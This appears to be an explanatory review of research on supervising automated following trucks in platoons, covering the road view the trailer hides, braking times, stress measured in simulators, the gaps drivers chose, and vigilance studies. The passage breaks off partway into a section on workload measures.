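# Supervising an automated following truck without a view of the road ahead

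## What the driver of a following truck is asked to do, and what the trailer hides

A truck platoon is two or more trucks that drive close together in one lane and exchange data by radio. A person usually drives the lead truck. Each following truck controls its own engine and brakes to stay a short distance behind the truck in front, and in some designs it also steers itself. The first published tests date from 1995, and teams in Europe, East Asia and North America have run many more since.

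Many of these designs keep a driver in the following truck as well. That driver mainly supervises, which means watching the automated system and being ready to correct it or take over. The driver does this while looking at the back of a trailer that may be only 10 or 15 m away. The distance between the trucks determines both how much road the driver can see and how much time the driver has to act.

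### How a platoon works

Trucks drive close together mainly to save fuel, because a truck in another's wake meets less air resistance. *Simulator and on-road testing of truck platooning* (Botelho, Duarte and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 30 experiments, reports savings of 2 to 18 per cent, depending on the gap, the load and the truck's place in the line. One of those experiments found an average saving of 5.2 per cent for standard trucks and no significant change once the gap exceeded 22 m. Short gaps also fit more trucks onto a stretch of road.

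Engineers usually state the gap between trucks in seconds, as a time gap, which is the distance from the rear of one truck to the front of the next divided by their speed. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), a time gap of 0.6 s is 13.3 m, 1.5 s is 33.3 m and 2 s is 44.4 m. The most common experimental setting, 10 m at 80 km/h, is a time gap of 0.45 s.

Ordinary adaptive cruise control cannot hold such gaps safely. It measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead with radar, a camera or lidar (a laser scanner), so it can respond only after it detects that vehicle slowing. In a line of trucks, these delays add up. If each truck reacts a little late and then brakes a little harder than the one in front, light braking by the lead truck becomes hard braking at the tail. Engineers call a line's ability to damp such disturbances string stability. According to Op den Camp and van de Sluis (2020),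 in *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks*, cruise control that relies on sensors alone achieves string stability only at fairly large distances, while radio makes it possible at short ones.

*V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) describes how trucks communicate by radio in ENSEMBLE, a European project that put trucks of up to seven brands into platoons on public roads. Each truck transmits the acceleration it is demanding from its own engine and brakes, so the truck behind receives the braking demand before the brakes have had any visible effect. The following truck's own sensors then confirm what is happening.

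A simple version of the control rule comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Cyclops*, who built a platoon of 1/14-scale trucks. Each following truck computes its target speed like this:

target speed = target speed of the truck ahead − 0.5 × (set gap − actual gap) − 0.1 × (rate at which that gap error grows)

The first term arrives by radio and makes the truck copy the truck in front. The other two come from the lidar and correct the remaining error. For example, if the gap is 0.1 m too short, the truck aims to go 0.05 m/s slower than the one in front.

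To join an ENSEMBLE platoon from behind, a truck sends a join request to the last truck. That truck accepts and sends the platoon's details, the two set up a secure channel, and the newcomer closes the gap if it needs to. The drivers do not have to confirm any of these steps. A driver can leave by switching the function off, braking or steering out of the lane. If too many radio messages go missing, the truck splits from the platoon automatically. When a car cuts in between two trucks, the rear truck drops back using only its own sensors and can close up again once the car has gone.

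### The driver's duty at each level of automation

The usual scale for describing who does what is that of SAE, the engineering society that publishes it. Zhang (2021), in *Taking Back the Wheel*, a doctoral thesis on the return from automated to manual driving, sets out the six levels. Applied to a truck, they come to this:

| SAE level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
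| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Controls either speed and distance or steering | Do the other half, watch the road, correct the system |
| 2 | Controls speed, distance and steering | Watch the road constantly and step in, even without a warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Take over when the system requests it or when a vehicle fault makes it necessary |
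| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Zhang points out that the scale fits platoons badly. The lead truck may run at Level 0 or 1 while the trucks behind it run at Level 3 or 4, so no single number describes the platoon. More seriously, at very short gaps a platoon has to handle its own emergencies even at the lower levels, where the driver is meant to do this under the scale.

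ENSEMBLE ran into this problem. Its first plan, from 2018, combined a time gap of 0.8 s with a driver who remained responsible. The project assessed the plan under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which grades each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily those involved can avoid harm. The plan received ASIL D, the most demanding grade. Willemsen and colleagues attribute this grade to combining a responsible driver with a 0.8 s gap. The resulting safety requirements were too strict for a system meant to reach the road soon.

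ENSEMBLE replaced the plan with two others. In the Platooning Support Function, the driver of the following truck stays responsible, steers (with lane assistance if the truck has it) and keeps a time gap of about 1.5 s. This is roughly Level 1, or Level 2 with lane centring. In the Platooning Autonomous Function, the gap is 0.3 to 1.2 s and nobody in the following truck has any driving duty. ENSEMBLE built and demonstrated only the support function. According to a summary of its economic analysis on the European website Connected Automated Driving, only the autonomous function offered fleet owners a direct business case, mainly because of driver costs.

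### How much of the road the trailer hides

The trailer hides a strip whose width can be calculated by similar triangles. At any distance from the driver's eye, the width equals the trailer's width multiplied by that distance and divided by the distance from the eye to the trailer. If the trailer is 2.55 m wide and the eye is 1.5 m behind the front of the following truck, a 15 m gap puts the eye 16.5 m from the trailer. At 100 m from the eye, the hidden strip is then 2.55 × 100 ÷ 16.5, or about 15 m wide. With a 2 s gap at 80 km/h, the eye is 45.9 m from the trailer, and the strip is about 6 m wide at the same distance.

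The 15 m strip is wider than four 3.5 m motorway lanes, but it is not centred on the truck's own lane. In a left-hand-drive truck, the driver might sit 0.6 m left of the cab's centreline. If both trucks keep to the middle of their lane on a straight road, the strip at 100 m then reaches about 4 m to the left of the driver's eye and 11 m to the right. It covers the truck's own lane, most of the overtaking lane and all of the hard shoulder, where a broken-down vehicle might be standing. On a bend, the driver can see partly past one side of the trailer.

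The trailer also hides things above the road. If the trailer is 4 m high and the driver's eye is 2.5 m above the road, a sign on a gantry 6 m up appears over the trailer's roof only when it is about 38 m away. At 80 km/h, the cab passes under it 1.7 s later. With a 2 s gap, the sign appears at 107 m, nearly 5 s before the cab reaches it.

The trailer ahead also obstructs cameras on the following truck. The scale trucks of Lee and colleagues steer by detecting lane markings with a forward camera, and at short gaps the trailer's rear entered the part of the image where the software searched for them. At a gap of 0.6 m, equivalent to 8.4 m at full size, the third truck left its lane. It stayed in its lane once the software cropped the trailer out of the image. A driver has no such fix, because supervising requires seeing the part of the scene that the trailer hides.

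### How long the driver has when the lead truck brakes

If the lead truck brakes at 6 m/s² from 80 km/h and the following truck fails to brake, the gap shrinks by half the deceleration times the square of the time. A gap of *g* metres therefore closes in √(2*g*/6) seconds, provided the lead truck is still moving. A 13.3 m gap closes in about 2.1 s, and the trucks collide with a speed difference of roughly 45 km/h.

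Those 2.1 s are the time to the collision, and the driver has to act much sooner. If both trucks can brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, and each second of delay uses up 22.2 m of the gap. The following truck avoids the lead truck only if the delay is no longer than the time gap, here 0.6 s. In practice, trucks do not brake equally hard. If the following truck can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 8.2 m more than the lead truck to stop, which reduces the allowable delay from 0.6 s to just over 0.2 s.

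| Time gap at 80 km/h | Gap | Hidden width 100 m from the eye | Time to collision if only the lead truck brakes, at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6.7 m | 31 m | 1.5 s |
| 0.6 s | 13.3 m | 17 m | 2.1 s |
| 0.8 s | 17.8 m | 13 m | 2.4 s |
| 1.5 s | 33.3 m | 7 m | 3.3 s |
| 2.0 s | 44.4 m | 6 m | 3.9 s |

No driver reliably acts within 0.6 s. For ENSEMBLE's public demonstration, Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, assumed that trained test drivers would stay fully alert for about three hours. Even so, they allowed 1.8 s: 0.40 s for the lead truck's braking to build up, 0.45 s for the driver to realise that the system had failed to respond, and 0.95 s to react. Drivers tend to need longer when automation has been doing the driving. Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues (2018), in *Requirements Review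 from EU projects*, cite a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which drivers took an average of 2.76 s to return to manual control after a request. That is longer than the 2.1 s available, but it does not predict how long a truck driver would take to respond to brake lights, because the averages in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s and the situations varied greatly in urgency.

Even with a gap of 1.5 s, a driver who starts to brake after 1.8 s would need about 7.2 m/s² to stop behind a lead truck that brakes at 6 m/s², and the legal minimum that a truck must show at inspection is 5 m/s². The longer gap is workable because the automation brakes first. The support function can apply up to 3.5 m/s², and if it does so at the same moment as the lead truck brakes, the following truck stops with about 4 m to spare. If more than 3.5 m/s² is needed, the system warns the driver and leaves the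 extra braking to the driver or to the truck's separate automatic emergency braking. Under the regulation in force for ENSEMBLE's trucks, that emergency system had to warn the driver at least 1.4 s before braking hard. At a 0.6 s gap, the warning would take up two thirds of the time to the collision.

Willemsen and colleagues concluded in their 2018 review, before ENSEMBLE had settled its design, that a platooning system cannot rely on the driver as its fallback, given the limited view and human reaction time. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for emergency braking at short gaps.

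### Failures that a driver could still catch

Many failures develop over many seconds, and some can be handled without a view of the road ahead. When radio messages start to go missing or a sensor degrades, the system can warn the driver and widen the gap. The driver can notice rain or a steep descent from the cab and increase the distance or stop platooning. A car that cuts in appears directly in front of the windscreen. A driver who knows which truck should be in front can also see whether the system has locked on to the wrong one, a check that Willemsen and colleagues leave with the driver in the support function. The driver can also tell from the lane markings beside the cab if the truck is wandering in its lane.

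Other failures are visible only to someone who can see past the trailer. The lead driver may not have noticed the end of a queue. The lead truck may be heading for a closed lane, or drifting towards the shoulder because its driver has fallen asleep, and the following truck will follow it. Debris can pass under the lead truck and emerge half a second before the following truck reaches it. In each case a driver who could see the road ahead could slow down or leave the platoon early, but the driver behind the trailer learns of the trouble when the lead truck's brake lights come on.

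Unintended braking belongs with these. Pezzano and colleagues examined 43 combinations of malfunction and traffic situation for the support function and rated only two as safety-critical, both involving a following truck that brakes for no reason with a car close behind it. They assumed that automatic emergency braking would always brake the truck if the platooning function failed to. Their remedies for the demonstration were a notice on the rear of the trucks and an escort vehicle behind the platoon. A supervising driver might have cancelled the braking, but a driver who cannot see the road ahead cannot tell whether the braking is needless or a response to a hidden hazard.

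A picture of the road ahead, such as live video from the front of the lead truck on a screen in the cab, might let the driver anticipate braking and start reacting before the lead truck brakes. It cannot shorten the reaction itself, which is too slow for a 0.6 s gap if it starts only when the lead truck brakes.

### What supervising does to attention

All of this assumes that the driver is paying attention, and research on supervision gives reason to doubt it. Four ideas from that research recur in the platooning experiments.

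The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in how reliably and quickly people detect rare signals. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in 1948 by having people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more after the first half-hour. Zhang attributes the decline to depleted attention and adds that monotony makes the mind more likely to wander. A truck driver supervising a reliable platoon has much the same task as Mackworth's subjects, but with far rarer signals.

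Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used the phrase "out of the loop" in 1995 for operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing because they have so little to do with it, and who then perform poorly when they must take over. A driver can be wide awake and still be out of the loop. Such a driver doesn't know what is currently happening, and a short gap between trucks leaves too little time to find out.

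Passive fatigue is a loss of alertness from having too little to do. In 2001, Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished it from active fatigue, which comes from long stretches of continuous adjustment, such as steering in heavy traffic. Automation removes the adjustments but leaves the monitoring, so it can relieve active fatigue while causing passive fatigue.

Endsley (1995) divides situation awareness into three parts: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The trailer interferes with all three because it blocks the driver's view. Even an attentive driver who cannot see a queue ahead cannot work out that the lead truck is approaching it too fast, and so does not expect the truck to brake. A screen showing the road ahead would restore the view but would not by itself relieve passive fatigue, and if it showed an empty motorway for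 three hours, it would be one more thing to monitor.

### What the measures of stress can show

Experimenters want to know whether driving close behind a trailer is stressful. They have no direct measure of stress, so they record drivers' bodily signs, track their eyes and ask them questions.

Skin conductance rises when sweat glands in the hands or feet become active, typically within a few seconds of an alarming event. It is a good sign of arousal (general bodily activation), but it does not distinguish fear from excitement or effort, and a warm cab or a moving hand also affects it. Heart rate responds to both mental strain and physical work, so it may rise when a driver takes the wheel, whether or not the driver is worried. Breathing tends to quicken under strain, but talking disrupts it. Because heart rate rises and falls with each breath, the two signals are easier to interpret together.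 All three measures vary widely between people, so the useful comparison is within one driver, between a short gap and a long one or between driving with and without a display.

If a driver's heart rate and skin conductance fall during the drive, the driver may have come to trust the system or may be sinking into passive fatigue. Fatigue would be a bad result, because the driver is supposed to take over in an emergency, but these readings could be mistaken for a sign of trust.

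Eye tracking records where a driver looks, for how long and how often. It can show that a driver never glanced at a warning, but not whether a driver who looked at the road took in what was there. A driver gazing steadily at the trailer may be concentrating, worrying or daydreaming.

Of these methods, only questionnaires let researchers identify a cause, because drivers can report that the gap felt too short or the screen was distracting. But the answers depend on what drivers remember and are willing to admit, and asking questions during the drive interrupts the monotony that the experimenter may want to study. Botelho and colleagues also note that drowsiness is hard to measure because drivers fight it in their own ways.

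None of these measures shows whether a person is fit to take over. Willemsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that no validated system could determine this from eye tracking, facial recognition or bodily signals. To find out, researchers have to stage a takeover and time it.

### How much of the evidence comes from simulators

Staging an emergency behind a real 40-tonne truck is dangerous, so much of the research on drivers has taken place in simulators. Botelho and colleagues searched two databases in October 2023 and identified 30 experiments. Ten used only a driving simulator, 17 used only a road or test track, and three used both. Real trucks are more common across the field as a whole, largely because studies of fuel and control technology need them.

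The balance is different for the 17 studies that dealt with human behaviour. By the review's descriptions, ten ran only in a simulator, five only on the road and two in both. Two of the simulator studies tested car drivers near a platoon rather than the truck drivers in it. The review may have missed relevant work, because it left out papers in German, Japanese or Korean, although Japan hosted ten of the 30 experiments and Germany six.

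A simulator can expose every participant to the same sudden braking at the same gap, which no road trial can do. It also removes the danger, so participants may be less tense at 10 m than they would be on a motorway. Botelho and colleagues list doubts about realism, small samples and experiments built on a single critical event among the weaknesses of the literature. The gaps tested are another limitation. A common design puts the driver in the second of two trucks at 80 km/h, 4 to 22 m behind the first. That is at most 1 s, and after its safety analysis ENSEMBLE ruled out following that closely when the driver is responsible.

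The length of an experiment matters most when studying fatigue. The simulated motorways were typically 2 to 10 km long, and a truck at 80 km/h covers 10 km in seven and a half minutes. Some experiments lasted much longer, including a Swedish one with 45-minute drives. On real roads, drivers platooned for up to 82 km, or about an hour. A long-haul driver's shift lasts eight to ten hours, and in 2018 Willemsen and colleagues found no data on how a full day or months of platooning affects drivers.

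## Japanese simulator tests of stress at gaps of 4, 8 and 12 metres

Japanese research on following drivers grew out of a May 2007 proposal by Japan's economy ministry to use information technology to cut vehicles' energy use. In 2008 NEDO, a state agency that funds energy research, began the Energy ITS project, which ran fully automated trucks on a test track. Tsugawa (2014), in *Results and issues of an automated truck platoon within the energy ITS project*, reports that three heavy trucks and a light truck drove at 80 km/h with gaps as short as 4.7 m. ITS Asia-Pacific gives the spacing as 4 m.

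At 80 km/h, 4 m is a time gap of 0.18 s, far too short for anyone in the following truck to prevent a collision by braking. A group at the University of Tokyo used a simulator to study whether a person could stay calm at that distance.

### How the Tokyo group measured stress

Zheng, Yamabe and colleagues (2015), in *Biosignal Analysis to Assess Mental Stress in Automatic Driving of Trucks*, recruited ten healthy men with an average age of 33. The men averaged 11 years of driving experience but drove only about seven times a month, and none had experienced automated truck driving. They sat in a simulator with a moving platform and a 360-degree screen, behind a projected truck.

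Each man completed two sessions. In each session, he first drove manually, trying to stay 20 to 30 m behind the lead truck. Three automated runs followed, at gaps of 4, 8 and 12 m in random order. Each run lasted five to eight minutes. The lead truck held 80 km/h for about five minutes and then, at an unpredictable moment, slowed to 30 km/h. In the manual run, the participant had to brake. In the automated runs, the following truck braked by itself, and the participant only had to sit and look straight ahead. He did not have to supervise the truck, so the experiment measured something closer to a passenger's stress than a supervisor's.

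A humidity sensor in a capsule taped to the right palm recorded how fast the hand was sweating. Electrodes on the cheek recorded electrical activity in the masseter, a jaw-closing muscle that people tend to tense under stress. Earlier researchers had measured neck and shoulder muscles, but those also tense when a driver steers.

Zheng and colleagues turned both signals into a stress score in the same way:

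1. They took the size of the signal, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and averaged it over a short window.
2. They smoothed the result with a five-point moving average.
3. They divided it by the participant's own average, so that a man who sweats heavily would not dominate the results.
4. They raised each value to the fourth power, averaged these over time and took the fourth root.

A signal that stayed at the participant's average throughout would score 1. The fourth power gives extra weight to short peaks. If a signal is at 1 for nine tenths of the time and at 3 for the rest, its ordinary mean is 1.2, but the fourth-power formula gives 1.73. A moment of alarm therefore raises the score much more than a long period of mild unease. Zheng and colleagues chose the formula because they expected brief events to matter most.

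### Shorter gaps and sudden braking

Both scores rose and ride comfort fell as the gap shrank. Participants rated comfort after each run on a scale from 1 (discomfort) to 5 (comfort). The hidden width in this table assumes the same trailer and eye position as before.

| Gap | Time gap at 80 km/h | Hidden width 100 m from the eye | Palm score | Jaw score | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 m, manual | 1.1 s | 10 m | 0.71 | 0.70 | 3.8 |
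| 12 m, automated | 0.54 s | 19 m | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| 8 m, automated | 0.36 s | 27 m | 1.21 | 1.51 | 1.9 |
| 4 m, automated | 0.18 s | 46 m | 2.26 | 2.29 | 1.3 |

The three automated gaps differed significantly from one another on both signals. Between manual driving and the 12 m gap, the jaw score rose significantly, but the palm score did not (p = 0.24). This comparison is hard to interpret because the manual run always came first and the participant was driving in it instead of sitting still.

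The lead truck's braking had a separate and larger effect. Averaged over all gaps, the palm score was 0.73 while the gap held steady and 1.79 when the lead truck slowed. The jaw score rose from 0.79 to 1.95. In the next table, F compares the variation that a factor produces with the variation left over, and partial eta squared is the factor's share of the two combined. All six results have p below 0.001.

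| Effect | Palm sweating | Jaw muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | F(3, 57) = 24.9, partial eta squared 0.58 | F(3, 57) = 64.2, partial eta squared 0.77 |
| Braking against steady following | F(1, 19) = 71.7, partial eta squared 0.79 | F(1, 19) = 116.2, partial eta squared 0.86 |
| Gap and braking in combination | F(3, 57) = 30.3, partial eta squared 0.61 | F(3, 57) = 59.8, partial eta squared 0.76 |

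The scores in the first table average steady following with braking. Zheng and colleagues report that stress rose gradually with closeness while the gap was steady, but sharply when the lead truck slowed. The steady palm scores average only 0.73 across the four gaps, so most of the 2.26 at 4 m in the first table must come from braking. During steady following at 4 m, participants were probably much less stressed than they were on average.

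The statistics also overstate the certainty. The second number in each bracket shows that the analysis treated the 20 sessions as 20 different people. With ten men, the bracketed numbers for the gap should be (3, 27). Effects this large would probably survive the correction, but they come from ten men who faced a new situation for a few minutes and knew the purpose of the study beforehand. Someone told an experiment is about stress at short gaps may well rate the shortest gap as the least comfortable.

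The fuel argument favours shorter gaps. Zheng and colleagues cite reductions in air resistance of about 8 per cent at 12 m and 17 per cent at 4 m. Closing the gap from 12 to 4 m would roughly double the reduction, but in the simulator it multiplied the palm score by 2.7.

### Closeness or a blocked view

Shortening the gap from 12 m to 4 m cuts the time available to react by two thirds, more than doubles the width of road that the trailer hides, and increases the trailer's apparent width from about 11 degrees to 26. Zheng and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their results cannot show whether the men feared a collision, disliked losing sight of the road or found it oppressive to have the trailer fill so much of their view.

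The braking result doesn't show whether nearness or the blocked view caused the stress, because nearness, surprise and the jolt of the platform would all produce a peak at the same moment. The trailer hides as much road in steady following as it does during braking, yet steady following produced far less stress, which suggests that a hidden road is not very upsetting in itself. But the blocked view could still have caused stress through surprise, because the men had no warning that the lead truck was about to slow. They may also have tensed their jaws because the platform jolted them.

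To separate the effect of the short gap from that of the blocked view, an experimenter would have to keep the gap fixed, for example at 8 m, and change only what the driver can see, such as by replacing the box trailer with a low flatbed or adding a forward-view display. If stress fell when drivers could see the road ahead, the blocked view would be part of the cause. If stress did not fall, a screen would be the wrong remedy for it, though it might still help drivers anticipate. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* studied both factors together in a simulator, with car drivers taking back control.

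Ordinary traffic gives a reason for caution about the blocked-view explanation, because drivers who control their own distance often follow large vehicles more closely than cars. Brackstone, Waterson and McDonald (2009), in *Determinants of Following Headway in Congested Traffic*, note that the very few studies of the question had found this for trucks. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that the driver sees less of the traffic ahead. Sayer, Mefford and Huang recorded people in instrumented cars behind cars and light trucks for *The Effects of Lead-Vehicle Size on Driver Following Behavior*, whose subtitle, "Is ignorance truly bliss?", alludes to the same idea. Perhaps a driver who cannot see brake lights three vehicles ahead has less to react to and so follows more closely. If so, a blocked view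 can make a driver less safe without causing any stress. However, these people were driving by hand at ordinary distances, and the same may not hold at 4 m.

### The distances at which SARTRE's drivers objected

SARTRE, a European project, planned platoons of cars that would follow a professionally driven truck or bus, leaving the people in the cars free to do other things. In *Safe Road Trains for Environment*, Larburu, Sanchez and Rodriguez (2010) studied how closely those people would be willing to follow. In a fixed simulator, 44 car drivers, 30 men and 14 women, followed a truck. Once the automation took over, the gap shrank steadily. Participants pressed one button when they began to feel uncomfortable and another, which ended the run, when they felt in danger.

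On average they pressed the first button at 16.9 m and the second at 7.5 m, which the project rounded down to 16 and 7 m. Women pressed both a little earlier than men. The averages fit the Tokyo comfort ratings fairly well, which were just below the middle of the scale at 12 m and close to "a little discomfort" at 8 m.

Drivers varied very widely around these averages, however. Larburu and colleagues give a figure of 13.3 m for the discomfort distances, apparently the standard deviation. They describe the distances as normally distributed, but a normal curve with that mean and spread would put one driver in ten below zero. More likely, a few people objected very early and pulled the average up. That would help explain why, in a questionnaire afterwards, 73 per cent of participants accepted a gap of 10 m as adequate and 55 per cent accepted 7.5 m. Acceptance fell sharply only at 5 m, to 11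 per cent.

Larburu and colleagues suggested 15 m for people new to platooning, with training to help them trust shorter gaps later.

### The gaps truck drivers chose on the road

*A First Investigation of Truck Drivers' On-the-Road Experience* (Yang, Shladover and colleagues, 2018) describes a California study of nine male fleet drivers with an average of 21 years in the job. They drove the second and third trucks in a line of three, with empty trailers, on a round trip of about 260 km in normal traffic. Cooperative adaptive cruise control, which adds radio messages to ordinary adaptive cruise control, controlled the engine and brakes. The drivers steered and could change the time gap or switch the system off at any time, while an experimenter sat beside them with a safety button.

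After the trip, the drivers ranked the five settings from 1 (most liked) to 5. Yang and colleagues compared these rankings with the time each driver had spent at each setting, and split the drivers into two groups by the gaps they had used.

| Time gap | Distance at 55 mph (89 km/h) | Average rank | Share of time, all drivers | Five cautious drivers | Four bolder drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
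| 0.6 s | 14.8 m | 4.0 | 29.7% | 2.8% | 63.4% |
| 0.9 s | 22.1 m | 3.8 | 12.0% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| 1.2 s | 29.5 m | 1.8 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| 1.5 s | 36.9 m | 2.6 | 7.5% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.8 s | 44.3 m | 2.9 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.9% |

The drivers preferred a gap of 1.2 s as a compromise. They said too many cars cut in at 1.8 s, and eight of the nine said it was hardest to see enough of the road to drive comfortably at 0.6 and 0.9 s. Their answers are direct evidence that the blocked view bothers professional drivers, even at gaps longer than those in any of the automated runs in Tokyo. The trailer can also hide obstacles. In one incident, the lead truck changed lanes to avoid a flat tyre lying in the road, and the truck behind had to follow it across quickly.

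The 0.6 s setting was the least liked but the second most used. One driver ranked it last but spent 65 per cent of his time there. Yang and colleagues suggest that he was curious, or felt safe because an experimenter was watching. Two others spent most of their time at 0.6 s but afterwards named 1.2 s as their favourite.

Car drivers have been less reluctant to follow closely. *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event* reports that drivers in a road test by Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, described in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, set the gap at 0.6 or 0.7 s for 80 per cent of their following time. This contrast fits the truck drivers' complaint, because a car ahead blocks much less of the view of the road than a trailer does. But it does not prove the complaint right, because cars also stop sooner than trucks.

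### What the drivers wanted on a screen

Two years before its stress experiment, the Tokyo group studied cab displays in *Human-machine interface system for simulation-based automatic platooning of trucks* (Zheng, Nakano and colleagues, 2013). According to *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026), participants in the simulator preferred displays that combined numbers and graphics and told them about their own vehicle. Truck drivers in a separate questionnaire likewise put system status, distance and speed ahead of information about the whole platoon.

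The Californian drivers had a status display of this kind, which showed which trucks were connected and which were braking. They rated its information about the other trucks 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness. Driving behind a real trailer made some of them also want information about the road ahead. When Yang and colleagues asked what the tablet lacked, one driver named the road ahead of the lead truck. When they asked what drivers would like to learn from the lead truck, three mentioned traffic or visibility ahead. People choosing between displays in a simulator may not think to ask for a view they haven't been offered.

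### Why comfort, stress and choice disagree

Different measures gave different results even within a single experiment. In Tokyo, comfort ratings were a full point lower at a 12 m gap than in manual driving, but palm sweating hardly changed. In the SARTRE simulator, drivers pressed the discomfort button at an average gap of 16.9 m, but in a questionnaire afterwards most accepted 10 m.

Part of the reason is timing. A button press records when someone first feels uneasy as the trailer approaches, while a questionnaire records a judgement made after nothing bad has happened. The Tokyo stress score depends heavily on a few seconds of braking, whereas a comfort rating covers the whole run, including minutes of mild dislike without sweating palms.

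When choosing a gap, the Californian drivers also weighed the view against cut-ins, their curiosity and their confidence in the brakes, which were weak on downhill stretches. Habit may have played a part too. The drivers used the system for longer on the return leg, averaging 3,001 seconds against 2,630 on the outbound leg. Yang and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

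The gap a driver chooses is a poor guide to what is safe for someone who has to supervise. Four of the nine Californian drivers spent most of their time at the 0.6 s gap, and at least three of those four said it was among the settings where they had the most trouble seeing enough of the road.

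## Dutch, British and Swedish experiments on the workload of supervising a platoon

The Tokyo experiment did not establish how demanding it is for a driver to keep watch, but two other research programmes came closer to measuring this. Heikoop's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning*, describes three experiments with automated cars that he carried out with colleagues from Delft University of Technology and the University of Southampton. In Sweden, the road research institute VTI put professional truck drivers in a simulated platoon. Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017) report the results in *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*.

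| Experiment | Participants | Vehicle ahead | Driving time | Driver's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cars, Southampton simulator | 22 ordinary car drivers | Car, about 4 m ahead | 3 × 40 min | Watch the road; in one run, also detect red cars; in another, do anything they liked |
| Letters, Southampton simulator | 33 ordinary car drivers | Car, about 4 m ahead | 3 × 40 min | Watch the road and think aloud; in two runs, also memorise letters |
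| Bridges, British motorways | 9 specially trained car-company employees | Car, about 1 s ahead | 2 × 32 min | Supervise a Tesla; in one drive, also report bridges |
| Swedish truck simulator | 24 truck drivers | Truck, 10 m ahead in two of the drives | 3 × 45 min | Steer in two drives; do nothing in the third |

Only the Swedish participants were truck drivers. Most of the people in the Southampton simulator were students or staff of the university. One of the 22 in the first experiment, a police officer, drove as part of his job, and two of the 33 in the second had not driven in the past year. The nine people on the motorway were also car drivers, but not typical ones, as they worked for a large automotive company, had completed extended driver training and had driven various supercars.

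In the Southampton simulator, each participant sat in the third of five cars travelling at 120 km/h. The cars steered, accelerated and braked by themselves. Heikoop gives the spacing as 9 m, or about 0.3 s, but that is the distance between the centres of successive cars. If the cars were 5 m long, only 4 m separated their bumpers, a time gap of 0.12 s. A car that close blocks part of the view of the road ahead, though much less than a trailer would.

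### How well people watched for 40 minutes

In the red-car experiment, which Heikoop and three colleagues published as *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress* (2017), each participant completed three runs with different instructions, in an order that varied from person to person. In every run, participants were instructed to monitor the road and intervene in a critical situation, although no such situation arose and the simulator would not have let them intervene. In the watch-only run they had nothing else to do. In the free-choice run they could read, eat or sleep, as long as they felt able to step in. In the detection run they pressed a button whenever they saw a red car. There were 70 red cars in 40 minutes, 59 of them in the oncoming lanes.

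In the detection run, participants reported 94.7 per cent of the red cars and pressed the button in 0.8 per cent of the intervals without one. The least successful participant found 87 per cent, and the detection rate stayed about level from the first five minutes to the last. Psychologists summarise such results with d′, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting both to z-scores. Here it is about 1.6 − (−2.4) = 4.0, where guessing would give 0.

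Heikoop concludes that the old saying that people are poor monitors does not apply to this task. Mackworth's subjects, watching a clock face, went from missing 16 per cent of the signals to 28 per cent over two hours. But the red cars in the simulator were easy to see, with no orange or brown cars to confuse them with. A red car also appeared every 34 seconds on average, far more often than a reliable platoon would fail.

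Heikoop calculates that even with 95 per cent of red cars detected, the 22 participants would have crashed 82 times in less than 15 hours of driving if every missed one had been a collision.

Other researchers found that performance declined steeply when the targets required judgement. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people ride in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. By the end of the drive, participants detected 30 per cent fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the watching as demanding and distressing.

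At each intersection, Greenlee's participants had to tell vehicles that had stopped safely from vehicles that had stopped dangerously and intruded into their lane, according to KTTZ, a Texas radio station. Greenlee attributed the decline to the attention this demanded. In a follow-up experiment, the ability to react to such hazards fell by up to 21 per cent after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Greenlee said in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, but that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

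Supervising a platoon resembles Greenlee's task more than Heikoop's. To tell whether the lead driver has noticed a queue, a driver must judge speeds and distances rather than look for a colour. The red cars were also mostly in places where the vehicle ahead did not hide them. The 95 per cent figure is good evidence that ordinary drivers can stay awake and keep looking for 40 minutes, but weak evidence that they would recognise a problem in time.

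### Workload and stress in the cars

Heikoop measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 per cent. He measured stress with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which participants complete before and after a task. It measures engagement, distress and worry.

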